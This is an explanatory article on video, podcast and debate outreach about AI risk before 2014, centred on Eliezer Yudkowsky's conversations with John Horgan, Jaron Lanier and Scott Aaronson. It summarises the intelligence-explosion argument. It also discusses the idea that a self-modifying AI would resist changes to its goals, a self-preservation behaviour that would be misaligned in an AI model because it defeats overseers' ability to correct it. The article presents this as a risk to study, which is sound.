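# Video, podcast and online debate outreach on AI risk before 2014

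## The people, the ideas and the recording formats before 2014

Between roughly 2007 and 2013, a small group of people warned publicly about AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence more capable than humans causes catastrophe, including human extinction. They made most of their case in essays and blog posts, but they also held webcam conversations on the discussion site Bloggingheads.tv, gave podcast interviews, posted videos of conference talks and, in 2011, debated the question in person at a trading firm.

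Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who never attended college, appears in most of these recordings. He had co-founded a nonprofit to work on AI risk, and he explained the problem to journalists, computer scientists, a philosopher and an economist. Several of them doubted that smarter-than-human AI was near, possible, or dangerous in the way he described.

### The claim

The case combined a claim about speed with a claim about goals. The claim about speed was that an AI able to do computer science could improve its own design, and the improved version could then improve it again. Yudkowsky summarized this some years later, answering the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In his version, an AI improves itself by some amount, delta, and the smarter version then finds a further improvement of k times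 delta. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and the process fizzles. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the gains cascade up to superintelligence. For example, if k is fixed at 0.5, all the improvements together never exceed twice the first, but if k is fixed at 1.5, the tenth improvement alone is about 38 times the first. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described such a cascade in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and his readers also called it "foom".

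Nobody had measured k, so Yudkowsky argued from indirect evidence. Computer chess had not run into diminishing returns once programs passed the human level. Humans had not needed exponentially bigger brains than chimpanzees. Human nerve fibers carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, and he saw no reason to think the brain's software was closer to optimal than its hardware. These points are evidence against the idea that human intelligence is a natural ceiling. They are much weaker evidence about the value of k, because human programmers improved the chess programs and natural selection improved the brains, so neither case involved a mind redesigning itself.

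Yudkowsky told Horgan that outcomes "are not good by default". He thought people could make them good, but only through hard work that the key actors might have no immediate incentive to do. He called the aim of that work Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed so that its goals are good for people. Part of the worry was that a bad goal would be hard to correct later. In 2011 he illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he does not want anyone to die. An AI able to rewrite itself would protect its present goals for the same reason, whatever they were. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not prove this formally, since the existing mathematics of decision-making failed when an agent modified the part of itself that did the modifying.

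He also told Horgan what would make him wrong. The intelligence explosion might never happen, the tricks engineers used to control weaker AI might also work on stronger AI, or any sufficiently advanced mind might be moved by moral truth and turn out nice. In any of those cases, he said, his institute's efforts would never have been necessary.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Speakers in these conversations usually called the subject the "singularity", and hardly anyone called it AI risk. "Singularity" loosely meant a future break in history caused by smarter-than-human intelligence, but speakers used the word for incompatible ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

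*Accelerating change* is the school of thought associated with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive.

The *event horizon* idea is from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In his view, humans have been the smartest things on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a future with something smarter in it will differ in kind from anything before. In the strong version of the idea, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to play at a chess computer's level to know where it will move. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the term "singularity", although the mathematician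 Stanislaw Ulam had reported in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had discussed an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs.

Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school, the *intelligence explosion*. Its core claim is that minds which can improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim, foom, is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

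Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict such a mind. It also contradicts Good's claim that the pace would change once the new minds were doing the research. Yudkowsky complained about people who mixed the schools into "Singularity paste". He complained more about a fourth meaning, which he thought people picked up from blog posts about newspaper articles, that the Singularity is a religion among nerds who expect some enormous nerd event.

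Interviewers could easily mistake other people's views for Kurzweil's, because he was the famous one. He had predicted human-level AI around 2030 and the singularity around 2045. John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv in 2008 and later wrote that it "didn't go well", because he had taken Yudkowsky for a Kurzweil disciple. When Horgan eventually asked how the two men differed, Yudkowsky listed eleven points. He did not think anyone could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, since AI is a software problem. He did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines or from copying the brain. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is at odds with the idea of accelerating change. The one threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software became capable of strong self-improvement,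 and he said nobody could know whether that was near or far.

Skeptics who came prepared to answer Kurzweil therefore had the wrong answer, because showing that exponential curves run out doesn't refute an argument that doesn't rely on them. The confusion also hid Yudkowsky's warning. People associated Kurzweil with a wonderful future, but Yudkowsky thought it was false to tell them they were on course for one.

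Friendly listeners made the same mistake. In *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blogger recommended one of the 2008 conversations, conceded that Yudkowsky might be "wildly optimistic about the timescale", and then reprinted his own column based on Kurzweil's dates. Cameron Reilly, an Australian podcaster who had Yudkowsky on his show at least twice, answered a doubtful listener by telling him to read Kurzweil's latest book. Yudkowsky's own side was partly responsible, because it had put the word "singularity" in the names of its institute and its conference. He eventually stopped using the word.

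### The institute and the blogs

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was behind much of this activity. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit and worked there as a research fellow. It ran a conference series, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012 and posted recordings of the talks. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Overcoming Bias was a blog about errors in human reasoning that Yudkowsky shared with Robin Hanson, an economist. In late 2008 they held a long written debate there on whether foom was likely. Dai and Crowley summarize the debate and its sequels in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

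LessWrong, a community site on the same themes, grew out of that blog. Yudkowsky published his introductory post on 23 February 2009 and announced on 5 March that readers could now publish there, according to riceissa's *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*. He wrote so much about reasoning partly because he had spent years failing to interest people in AI risk directly, and had concluded that he must first teach them the basics they needed to follow the argument.

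Yudkowsky also announced his video conversations on the blogs, where readers critiqued them in the comments. In *With whom shall I diavlog?* (June 2009), he asked whom he should talk to next, noting that Bloggingheads.tv could not get the President of France but had some standing with "mid-rank celebrities and academics". The thread drew 163 comments. Several readers proposed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and his conversation with Yudkowsky was online by mid-August.

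### How Bloggingheads.tv worked

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched Bloggingheads.tv on 1 November 2005. According to The New York Sun's *Two Bloggers Set Up a Web Site To Go Head to Head* (November 2006), the site grew out of their long telephone calls, which Kaus had found more useful than anything he wrote. The Brown Daily Herald's *Econ prof Loury takes on the blogosphere* (2007) described how two people called each other and each recorded video of themselves while they talked. Viewers saw them side by side on a split screen. The site called the result a "diavlog", from "dialog" and "vlog".

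A diavlog ran for about an hour without commercial breaks and usually without a moderator. A Time critic who watched the early episodes noticed that the speakers routinely spent ten rambling minutes on one topic, which he preferred to the frequent changes of subject on cable television. Staying on one topic suited an argument with several unfamiliar steps. When a speaker was new to the site, the conversation was often closer to an interview, with a regular contributor asking the questions.

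Under each video, the site listed the topics in order and linked to each, so viewers didn't have to watch the full hour. The topics for the conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier included "Is there anything but quarks?" and Clippy, Microsoft's animated paper clip. Viewers could also make a link to any moment in a video. The Sun reported that regulars called these links "dingalinks", after the site's engineer, Greg Dingle. In the comments on *BHTV Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky* (2008), one reader supported a complaint about Lanier with a link to 78 seconds of the video. Viewers could also download the audio as an mp3. A redesign in October 2006 added a forum and comments on each diavlog. Users had to register for these, but anyone could watch.

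The production was rough. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2007), in *From blogger to blogginghead*, explained that each speaker was really staring into a computer camera. Two years later, in National Geographic's *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools*, he called it a volunteer gig and recalled crackly cell phone connections and the strain of pretending that a lens was a human head. An early guest from Talking Points Memo never worked out the volume control on his headset. Aaronson (2009), in *Archive for August, 2009*, apologized for not realizing that the sun would set while he spoke. Factual mistakes also stayed in. After his first appearance, Zimmer (2007), in *Bloggingheads Is Up*, invited viewers to check his facts in the comments because he could not strike out what he had said.

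The site grew quickly after investors came in at the start of 2007. On 24 October that year, it reached an arrangement with The New York Times, which began showing selected segments in the opinion section of its video pages. Parts of a webcam conversation could now reach the newspaper's audience.

The more important part of the site for AI was Science Saturday, a weekly program that Horgan and another science writer, George Johnson, usually presented. Yudkowsky's first three diavlogs all went up on Saturdays. The program continued after several well-known science writers left in 2009, and ended on 24 December 2011.

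### Podcasts and online video

A podcast was a series of audio files that a listener subscribed to, but hosts could not assume that everyone knew how to subscribe. Reilly gave listeners to his show, *G'Day World*, three ways to do so (email, iTunes or a web feed) and a link to Wikipedia for anyone who needed an explanation. They could also leave voice comments on a telephone line or buy a transcript from an outside firm. Conversations did not have to follow a plan, and one episode with Yudkowsky that was supposed to cover his essay on the virtues of rationality was spent on religion instead. The *October 28, 2009 Episode* (2009) of *The Future and You* was more focused. In half an hour, Yudkowsky discussed Friendly AI, his estimate of the odds of building it, and why he thought it might be monumentally dangerous to reach AI by evolving software.

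Video was harder for people to use. The blogger who recommended the Lanier conversation could not get the embedded player to work and had to give a plain link. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog had not watched it because he had only a slow dial-up connection. Transcripts came late, if at all. Volunteers transcribed the 2010 conversation with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci for MIRI's *New Transcript* (January 2013). The Aaronson conversation followed in a second MIRI notice, also titled *New Transcript* (May 2013), almost four years after the recording. Before the transcripts appeared, anyone who wanted to quote either conversation had to find the passage in the recording and write it down themselves.

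In the table below, the dates of the Bloggingheads conversations up to November 2009 are those of Yudkowsky's blog announcements, as riceissa lists them, except that the Aaronson entry has the date of Aaronson's own post. The announcements may have come some days after the recordings. Some of these conversations were not mainly about AI. The one with Adam Frank, for instance, was about religious experience.

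| Date | Format | Participants | Length, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Conference talks posted online | Speakers at the Singularity Summit | – |
| 7 June 2008 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and John Horgan, science journalist | – |
| 1 November 2008 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and Jaron Lanier, computer scientist | 84 min 43 s |
| 13 December 2008 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, researcher on aging | – |
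| 26 January 2009 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and Will Wilkinson, host of the site's program "Free Will" | – |
| 23 March 2009 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and Adam Frank, astrophysicist | – |
| 17 August 2009 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | – |
| 28 October 2009 | Podcast, *The Future and You* | Yudkowsky as guest | 30 min |
| 16 November 2009 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and Robert Greene | – |
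| 2010 | Bloggingheads.tv | Yudkowsky and Massimo Pigliucci, philosopher | – |
| June 2011 | Live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm | Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, economist | – |

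## The 2008 dialogues with John Horgan and Jaron Lanier on AI as religion

In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity that included an essay by Horgan calling the idea religious. That month, he made the same criticism to Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a similar criticism on the site in November. Horgan focused mainly on believers' wish to escape death, while Lanier focused more on how they reasoned, a criticism that is harder to answer.

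### Horgan's essay

Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, admitted that he would love the singularity to be near. He was 54, with a bad knee and a poor memory, and the singularity he had in mind would fix both. People would first add chips to their brains, and later copy their minds into computers ("uploading") and live there happily forever. He pointed out that enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec tended to be specialists in computers, and reported that brain specialists found the idea naive.

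The enthusiasts estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections across which nerve cells send electrical pulses to one another. If a brain has a quadrillion synapses and each processes ten pulses a second on average, they reasoned, it performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. IBM's Blue Gene/P supercomputer could reach 3 quadrillion in its largest configuration, though no customer had ordered one that big. Horgan agreed that, on the trends of the time, supercomputers would pass 10 quadrillion within a decade.

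Horgan did not think this would bring anyone close to a mind, because the calculation assumes that a brain computes only through pulses. Synapses constantly form, strengthen and dissolve. Researchers had found scores of types of neuron in the visual system alone, and hormones and growth factors also affect thinking. Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who ran a neuroscience institute, told him that the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice. Eric Kandel, another Nobel laureate, said "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. When Horgan updated the essay eight years later as *The Singularity and the Neural Code* in Scientific American, he still held that uploading would be impossible until scientists cracked the neural code, the unknown rules by which activity in neurons carries thoughts and memories. Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious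 Doctrine?*, took up the point that each mind may be irreducible and unpredictable, which would make extracting one from a brain extremely difficult.

Horgan also cited the field's record. Half a century earlier, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence within a generation. Minsky now conceded that the most powerful computers lacked the common sense of a toddler and could not tell cats from dogs unless painstakingly programmed to.

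At the end of his essay, Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it was the rapture for nerds. He thought the yearning for transcendence was understandable, but wanted engineers to work on poverty, climate change and nuclear proliferation instead of escapist fantasies. *The Singularity*, a post on the political writer Andrew Sullivan's blog, reprinted this passage but none of the essay's neuroscience.

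IEEE Spectrum's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, treated the singularity's timetable and promise of immortality as religious, but not the idea that machines could think. It mocked the "creed" of the singularitarians, as believers were called, and complained that they always predicted their marvels soon enough to save their own lives. But it also described the brain as a very odd computer and said that building a conscious machine was a matter of time. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, two neuroscientists who specialized in consciousness, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were confident that it would happen. The introduction also mentioned versions of the singularity without everlasting life.

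Horgan's evidence about the brain is good evidence against uploading. It counts against an intelligence explosion only if engineers must understand the brain before they can build something intelligent, and Yudkowsky did not believe they must. He later told Horgan that one can build an airplane without being an expert on birds, although it would be hard without some general notion of how a wing pushes down air. Programs have since learned to tell cats from dogs by training on labeled photographs, without anyone first deciphering the neural code. This weakens Horgan's argument if it is extended from uploading to AI in general, but it does not affect his doubts about uploading and consciousness.

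### The June dialogue and Yudkowsky's later reply

Yudkowsky posted the conversation on Overcoming Bias on 7 June 2008, and readers left 37 comments. Horgan later said it went badly because he had come prepared to question a disciple of Kurzweil. Much of his essay, including its points about processor speeds and brain chips, was useless against Yudkowsky.

One viewer called Horgan a sloppy thinker but thought he "got the better of" Yudkowsky if the exchange was treated as a status contest over whether AI research looked credible. The viewer wrote that if convincing people outside the field mattered, Yudkowsky needed an answer to the charge of apocalyptic religion. He considered the charge devastating, though somewhat illogical, and said Yudkowsky would hear it again.

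Horgan returned to the subject in his 2009 essay "Science Cult". In Scientific American, Carl Zimmer, who called the essay devastating, quoted its warning about "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Many years later, the journalist Cade Metz was still using the comparison. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, someone who had discussed the comparison with him at length objected that it did not adequately explain what the believers were thinking.

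Yudkowsky's fullest reply came in their later written interview, which Horgan published after Minsky's death in January 2016. Horgan repeated his description of the singularity as an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy that distracts people from serious problems, and asked why he was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether self-improvement builds on itself or stalls depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapists in either case, so finding them among believers in the singularity is weak evidence about the algorithms.

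Yudkowsky compared this to a child's fear of goblins in the closet. Someone who disbelieves in the goblins because only foolish people believe in them is right, but his method is bad, since he would disbelieve in them even if they were there. It is better to open the closet. Nobody could yet do that with self-improving AI, so Yudkowsky proposed looking through the crack in the door by asking what else should be true if such an AI were going to fizzle.

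A defender of singularitarians had made much the same point before either dialogue. *Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on a blog critical of futurists, includes the defender's reply to a list of objections, one of which called singularitarians religious cultists. The defender granted that some of the motives were similar, but noted that people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons. Patients take both because they want to get well, even though only antibiotics work.

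Horgan's suspicion about motives had some basis, because Yudkowsky had at least one of the hopes that Horgan attributed to believers, though he did not give it as a reason for his forecast. In the same interview, Horgan asked him whether he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg, and at immortality. Yudkowsky said that he had no wish to be a cyborg, and complained that Horgan was tacking on a detail. Each extra detail makes a story less likely to be true, even though it can make it sound more plausible. He was less dismissive of immortality. He thought that living literally forever looked hard, because physicists would have to be wrong about the basic character of physical law. But he wanted to live one more day and expected to want the same tomorrow, and he joked that this proved by induction that he wanted to live forever.

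### Lanier's case

Yudkowsky posted the 84-minute conversation with Lanier on 1 November 2008. He described its topics as reductionism, zombies and "questions that you're not allowed to answer", and regretted that it had turned into more of an interview than a dialogue. Many viewers said Lanier was hard to follow, but his argument makes more sense alongside what he had written elsewhere.

Lanier had been making the religion charge since at least December 2000, when Wired published his essay "One-Half of a Manifesto", which attacked what he called cybernetic totalism. The Emergent Epistemology Salon, a discussion group that had met to talk about the essay, reprinted its opening in a notice titled *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008). Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Lanier objected to the belief that patterns of information are the best way to understand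 all of reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns, but not to using cybernetics as a way of thinking about people. He thought that treating a great metaphor as the only one distinguished dogmatic religion from humble science.

Lanier thought that this belief did practical harm, beginning with bad software. His example was Clippy, which popped up in Microsoft Office to offer help it guessed the user wanted. He treated Clippy as a pure expression of AI culture. One viewer who disliked the argument summarized it as saying that people who believed in strong AI, meaning a machine with a mind like a person's, had written bad software and would probably write more, so it was better in practice to reject the belief. That argument is about how the belief affects engineers, and it could be true whether or not strong AI is possible.

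Lanier also worried about responsibility. Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008), dated the same day as the dialogue, quotes him as seeing no difference between machine autonomy and "the abdication of human responsibility". On this view, saying that a computer decided something excuses whoever built it or chose to obey it. The financial crisis was then at its height, and a viewer understood Lanier to be blaming much of it on financiers who had trusted overly simple models of the economy and of their own position. Lanier criticized IQ tests for the related reason that a three-digit score suggests more precision than the test has. One reader replied that rounding the score would only add errors, and that anyone who did not want the last digit could ignore it.

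Viewers found Lanier's views on consciousness the most frustrating part of his case. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, Lanier joked that real zombies exist but can be detected only if they are philosophers, because a zombie has a different philosophy. He named Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for arguing that science can fully explain consciousness, as an obvious case. In the dialogue, Lanier resisted attempts to explain consciousness, which he said was not a phenomenon at all. He also said that whether a computer can be intelligent makes no difference and is not worth discussing.

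One reader at first thought Lanier's argument was nonsense, but later came up with a defense of it. In 2008 mathematicians had strong evidence, but no proof, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Someone who cannot find the three primes for 20,145 should assume that they exist and that he has not looked hard enough. But evidence about numbers could never show that North Dakota is the sum of three primes, because North Dakota is not a number. Lanier might have been making a similar point about consciousness. Science has explained so many objects that it will probably explain the next puzzling one, but consciousness is what perceives objects, so that record may not apply to it. The reader was unsure whether he agreed with this argument, but thought it was coherent. He also suggested that Lanier may have meant machine consciousness when he called machine intelligence not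 worth discussing, and that if so, Lanier was probably right.

Even Kurzweil, a main target of the manifesto, accepted some of this. In *One Half of an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he wrote that science has no way to measure another being's experience, and that this leaves an important role for philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion". But an argument about experience does not address the forecast Yudkowsky cared about, because an AI could improve itself and do enormous damage whether or not it felt anything.

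Lanier's point about unknowns applies fairly well to Yudkowsky's argument. As one reader reconstructed the point, science works best on a problem with one unknown and many knowns. Researchers work at the edge of what is known, where they can check each new piece against what they already have. When someone takes on a very large question at once, perhaps half of the statements he is working with are facts, and his conclusions will depend as much on his assumptions as on his evidence. This reminded Lanier of how religious people reason. Yudkowsky's argument starts with software that did not yet exist and depends on a rate of improvement that nobody had measured.

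### The false belief that Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky took "religious" to mean that he believed something false, and he wanted Lanier to tell him what it was. Early in the conversation he also asked a question he had used before, whether Lanier could name something untrue that he himself believed. He meant both questions to turn a complaint about attitudes into a claim they could examine.

Lanier did not give Yudkowsky a specific false belief to defend. About 20 minutes in, Lanier seemed to one viewer to accept that he held a belief he could not justify, and then to deny that this was the point. The viewer was puzzled, because he found the admission perfectly defensible and Lanier had begun by asking for sounder standards of knowledge. Around the 29th minute, Lanier denied making a statement that Yudkowsky had attributed to him, but another viewer checked and insisted that he had made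 it. Lanier said more than once that he had been having this discussion for decades.

If the reconstruction about unknowns is right, Lanier named no false belief because he was not accusing Yudkowsky of holding one. A person can reason badly from scanty evidence and reach conclusions that are unsupported but not demonstrably false. Lanier could have said this and named the step in Yudkowsky's argument that he thought had the least support, but as far as viewers' accounts show, he never did. Yudkowsky kept asking for an error when he could have asked which step went beyond the evidence.

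Lanier and Yudkowsky did disagree about at least one matter of fact. Lanier quoted the chemist Linus Pauling's advice that the way to get good ideas is to have many and throw out the bad ones, and he seemed to think that the brain works by a kind of evolution. Yudkowsky thought that the brain does something more sophisticated. Brain scientists could in principle find out who was right, but the two men moved on to other topics.

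### How viewers judged the Lanier dialogue

The announcement drew 66 comments, and most commenters who took a side agreed with Yudkowsky. They complained that Lanier changed the subject, appealed to his own experience of building algorithms and laughed instead of giving reasons. One viewer who came from Bloggingheads.tv had expected to sympathize with Lanier but found his reasoning circular. Another, who had always found AI and singularity people off-putting, said he had become more sympathetic to them because Lanier was unable to defend his position.

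A few readers thought Yudkowsky had lost. One told him that his logic had reached its limits, that he had drawn on too narrow a set of tools to match Lanier's breadth, and that his regret about not interrupting more was an excuse. This reader worried that everyone else in the thread had taken Yudkowsky's side. Another said that Yudkowsky could not cope with anything that did not fit into neat logical categories, and that he lacked the mathematics for what was really an engineering problem. The same reader called belief in superhuman AI "tantamount to religious fanaticism", arguing that there was no evidence for such a machine and that nobody knew what it would look like.

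Other commenters thought the thread had missed Lanier's position. The most persistent had met Lanier more than a decade earlier and admitted that liking him might have colored their view. This commenter thought Lanier had decided early on that he and Yudkowsky shared too few premises to argue. In this account, the two disagreed about what anyone can know and what humanism is, and at one point Yudkowsky protested that he was a humanist too. Lanier saw himself as an engineer who had built things and Yudkowsky as a theorist, so he urged Yudkowsky to be a better scientist. The commenter took the laughter to be polite frustration.

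The replies to this were fair. One reader asked why Lanier had agreed to talk to a research fellow of the Singularity Institute if he didn't want to discuss AI. Another said that two people who can hold a conversation must share some premises, and that the two speakers should have found those and reasoned from them. A third thought it odd that the philosopher had wanted specifics and the engineer had refused to give any.

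Someone in the thread also suggested reading stronger critics. A person can believe that the brain is entirely physical and still doubt that computation is the right model for it. Computer scientists such as Brooks and Terry Winograd had argued for versions of this view more carefully than Lanier did on camera. The thread is therefore poor evidence of how good the case against Yudkowsky was. It is also poor evidence about the audience, because the commenters were mostly readers of his own blog.

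*Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (Reetz, 2009) gives an account from outside that circle. According to Reetz, Lanier's main criticism was that AI believers were so attached to escaping death, and so sure they could build a mind, that they could no longer investigate anything objectively. Reetz thought Yudkowsky could have made the same criticism of Lanier, who treated human consciousness as special and close to magical. He compared the pair to a Baptist minister and a Catholic priest who each think they are the more atheistic. He described Lanier as a priest who could not stop doing science in the basement and Yudkowsky as a scientist who could not help wanting to build a god.

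Several commenters on Overcoming Bias also said Lanier was the religious one. One of them said he would not change his mind about consciousness because it would hurt too much. Yudkowsky would later object when Horgan dismissed a view by citing a motive for holding it, and the argument is no better when Yudkowsky's supporters use it, because Lanier's reasons for wanting consciousness to be inexplicable have no bearing on whether it is. Only one or two people in the thread said the comparison with religion fit neither man.

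### Trust in the forecasters and the truth of the forecast

Yudkowsky was right that nobody's hopes can change what self-improving software would do. But most viewers could not assess the software question themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust him, and his motives matter for that. Bayes's rule, the theorem about evidence that Yudkowsky cited against Horgan, shows how much they matter.

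Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a viewer thinks an intelligence explosion has a 10% chance of happening, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears an expert endorse the idea. An impartial expert might endorse it 60% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9, and the viewer should now think the chance is 40%. An expert who longs for the singularity might endorse it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% if it is false. That ratio is only 1.125, so the viewer should end up at about 11%.

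These numbers are invented, but they show how far the religion charge should lower a viewer's estimate. If Horgan convinces the viewer that Yudkowsky is a wishful thinker, the estimate should drop from 40% to about where it began. It should fall lower only if wishful thinkers are more likely to endorse false claims than true ones. Horgan went much further when he called the singularity a fantasy. Yudkowsky also went too far when he said that this way of forecasting "never works", because it is sensible to discount a biased witness.

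It is also unclear how biased Yudkowsky was in the direction Horgan suspected. He told people that AI would turn out badly by default, which is a strange thing to believe for comfort. The belief would not save anyone, either. As a LessWrong commenter later pointed out, a person who does nothing about AI disasters still benefits if others prevent them, whereas religions often threaten unbelievers with oblivion. Self-importance is a more plausible bias than hope. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post on LessWrong, noted that some of Yudkowsky's statements were easy to read as claims that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. Listeners could not verify such a claim and tended to suspect him of seeking status, so it hurt his credibility even if it was true.

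A listener who can follow the arguments can look for gaps in them and has less need to ask about motives. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a much later post, looked for gaps in the arguments from the period of these dialogues and just before. It concluded that very high confidence in a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump to superhuman AI, was unreasonable in the early and middle 2000s, because its advocates had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slow one. When other people published such arguments, a number of readers moved toward the slow view. This gap is a better reason for doubt than anything Horgan said about rapture, and Lanier could have made a similar objection if he had gone through the argument step by step.

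Lanier's point about unknowns does bear on the forecast itself. If there are too many unknowns to reason about smarter-than-human AI, nobody is justified in being confident that it is coming or in dismissing it as Horgan did. Yudkowsky partly agreed, since he did not claim to know when AI would arrive. But he thought an intelligence explosion was probable, and Lanier's objection has some force against that view.

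Horgan's complaint about neglected problems depends on the same probability. Yudkowsky conceded that if the explosion never comes, the money spent on his institute could have bought mosquito nets against malaria. If it does come and nobody has prepared, he said, the children those nets saved will grow up to be killed by machines. A donor choosing between the two has to estimate how likely the explosion is, despite the unknowns.

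## The 2009 dialogue with Scott Aaronson on how far off AI is

Unlike Lanier, Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky which step of the argument he doubted most, which was how soon AI would arrive. Aaronson was an MIT computer scientist who studied quantum computers and the limits of what any computer can do efficiently. On Bloggingheads.tv in August 2009, he agreed that machines could in principle outthink people, but said that for all he knew such machines were thousands of years away. MIRI cited the conversation in its article *When Will AI Be Created?*, and people on Twitter were still ridiculing his answer in 2023.

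Aaronson wrote in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the conversation was mostly about the singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and he apologized if the two men had agreed too much. Some viewers found it bland. One thought Yudkowsky had repeated familiar arguments from his blogs while Aaronson stayed on the defensive. Another noticed that Yudkowsky had acted as the interviewer, and wished Aaronson had raised topics of his own.

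In the comments on his post, Aaronson set two conditions for taking the singularity as seriously as Yudkowsky did. It would have to be near, and people would need at least a fighting chance of steering it toward heaven on earth and away from an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He wrote that anyone who believed both would be sensible to be "really, really obsessed" with it.

### What Aaronson granted and what he disputed

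In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson recalled that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but his "uncertainty was in the exponent" about how long it would take, and thousands of years seemed plausible. Yudkowsky was incredulous, and Aaronson doubled down.

Being uncertain in the exponent means not knowing how many zeros the answer has. If AI is 10^x years away, then x = 1 means a decade, x = 2 a century and x = 4 ten thousand years. One commenter took Aaronson to be predicting more than 1,000 years, which is a much stronger claim than not knowing x. Taken literally, Aaronson's version allows for AI to arrive soon. Suppose, for illustration, that x is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4. The chance of AI within a century is then one in three, and the chance within 20 years is about 10%. A 10% chance of something that might kill everyone would deserve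 a good deal of attention, so this much uncertainty was not a reason to set the subject aside.

Aaronson did not think he was quite that ignorant, though. In *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay he wrote before the conversation, he said that if someone forced him at gunpoint to guess, he would expect "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with obvious potential for surprises along the way.

Aaronson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how AI would come about. Yudkowsky pictured nine people in a basement building Friendly AI. Aaronson objected that science does not progress that way. One viewer thought this was a good point, because if Friendly AI needed a lot of new mathematics, an isolated team could hardly produce it all. Aaronson told a reader that he did not think AI had a single "key", and certainly did not expect anyone to discover one soon.

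About 25 minutes in, they discussed whether an AI would stick to the goals its makers gave it. Aaronson observed that people still want food and sex however intelligent they are. Yudkowsky asked why designers who could give a machine one stable value should expect other values to emerge. Aaronson answered that humans work that way. A viewer replied that genes have only limited control over a brain that largely organizes itself, so evolution could not simply write in the values that would have served it best, implying that programmers could do better. Aaronson's comparison with people now seems more apt than the viewer's reply, because engineers train large neural networks instead of writing out their behavior line by line.

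### Why he expected a long wait

Aaronson wrote his essay after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He shared Kurzweil's hopes. He wrote that, given a button that would end loneliness, disease and death, he would hesitate about five seconds before lunging for it, and that he would grant rights to machines that asked for them with originality, humor and wit. But he saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed, where Kurzweil saw steady exponential progress.

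Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. The most important came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly, know exactly what would count as a solution, and still have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. Aaronson did this with P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He thought AI also had easier unanswered questions of this kind. He had learned to hedge when asked how long the original problem would take, because even the greatest mathematicians could not tell at the outset how far away a solution was.

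He also thought that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. He could not say what might make uploading a brain seem silly, but he thought the lack of a counterargument mattered less for forecasts centuries ahead. He applied the same caution to quantum computers, his own subject.

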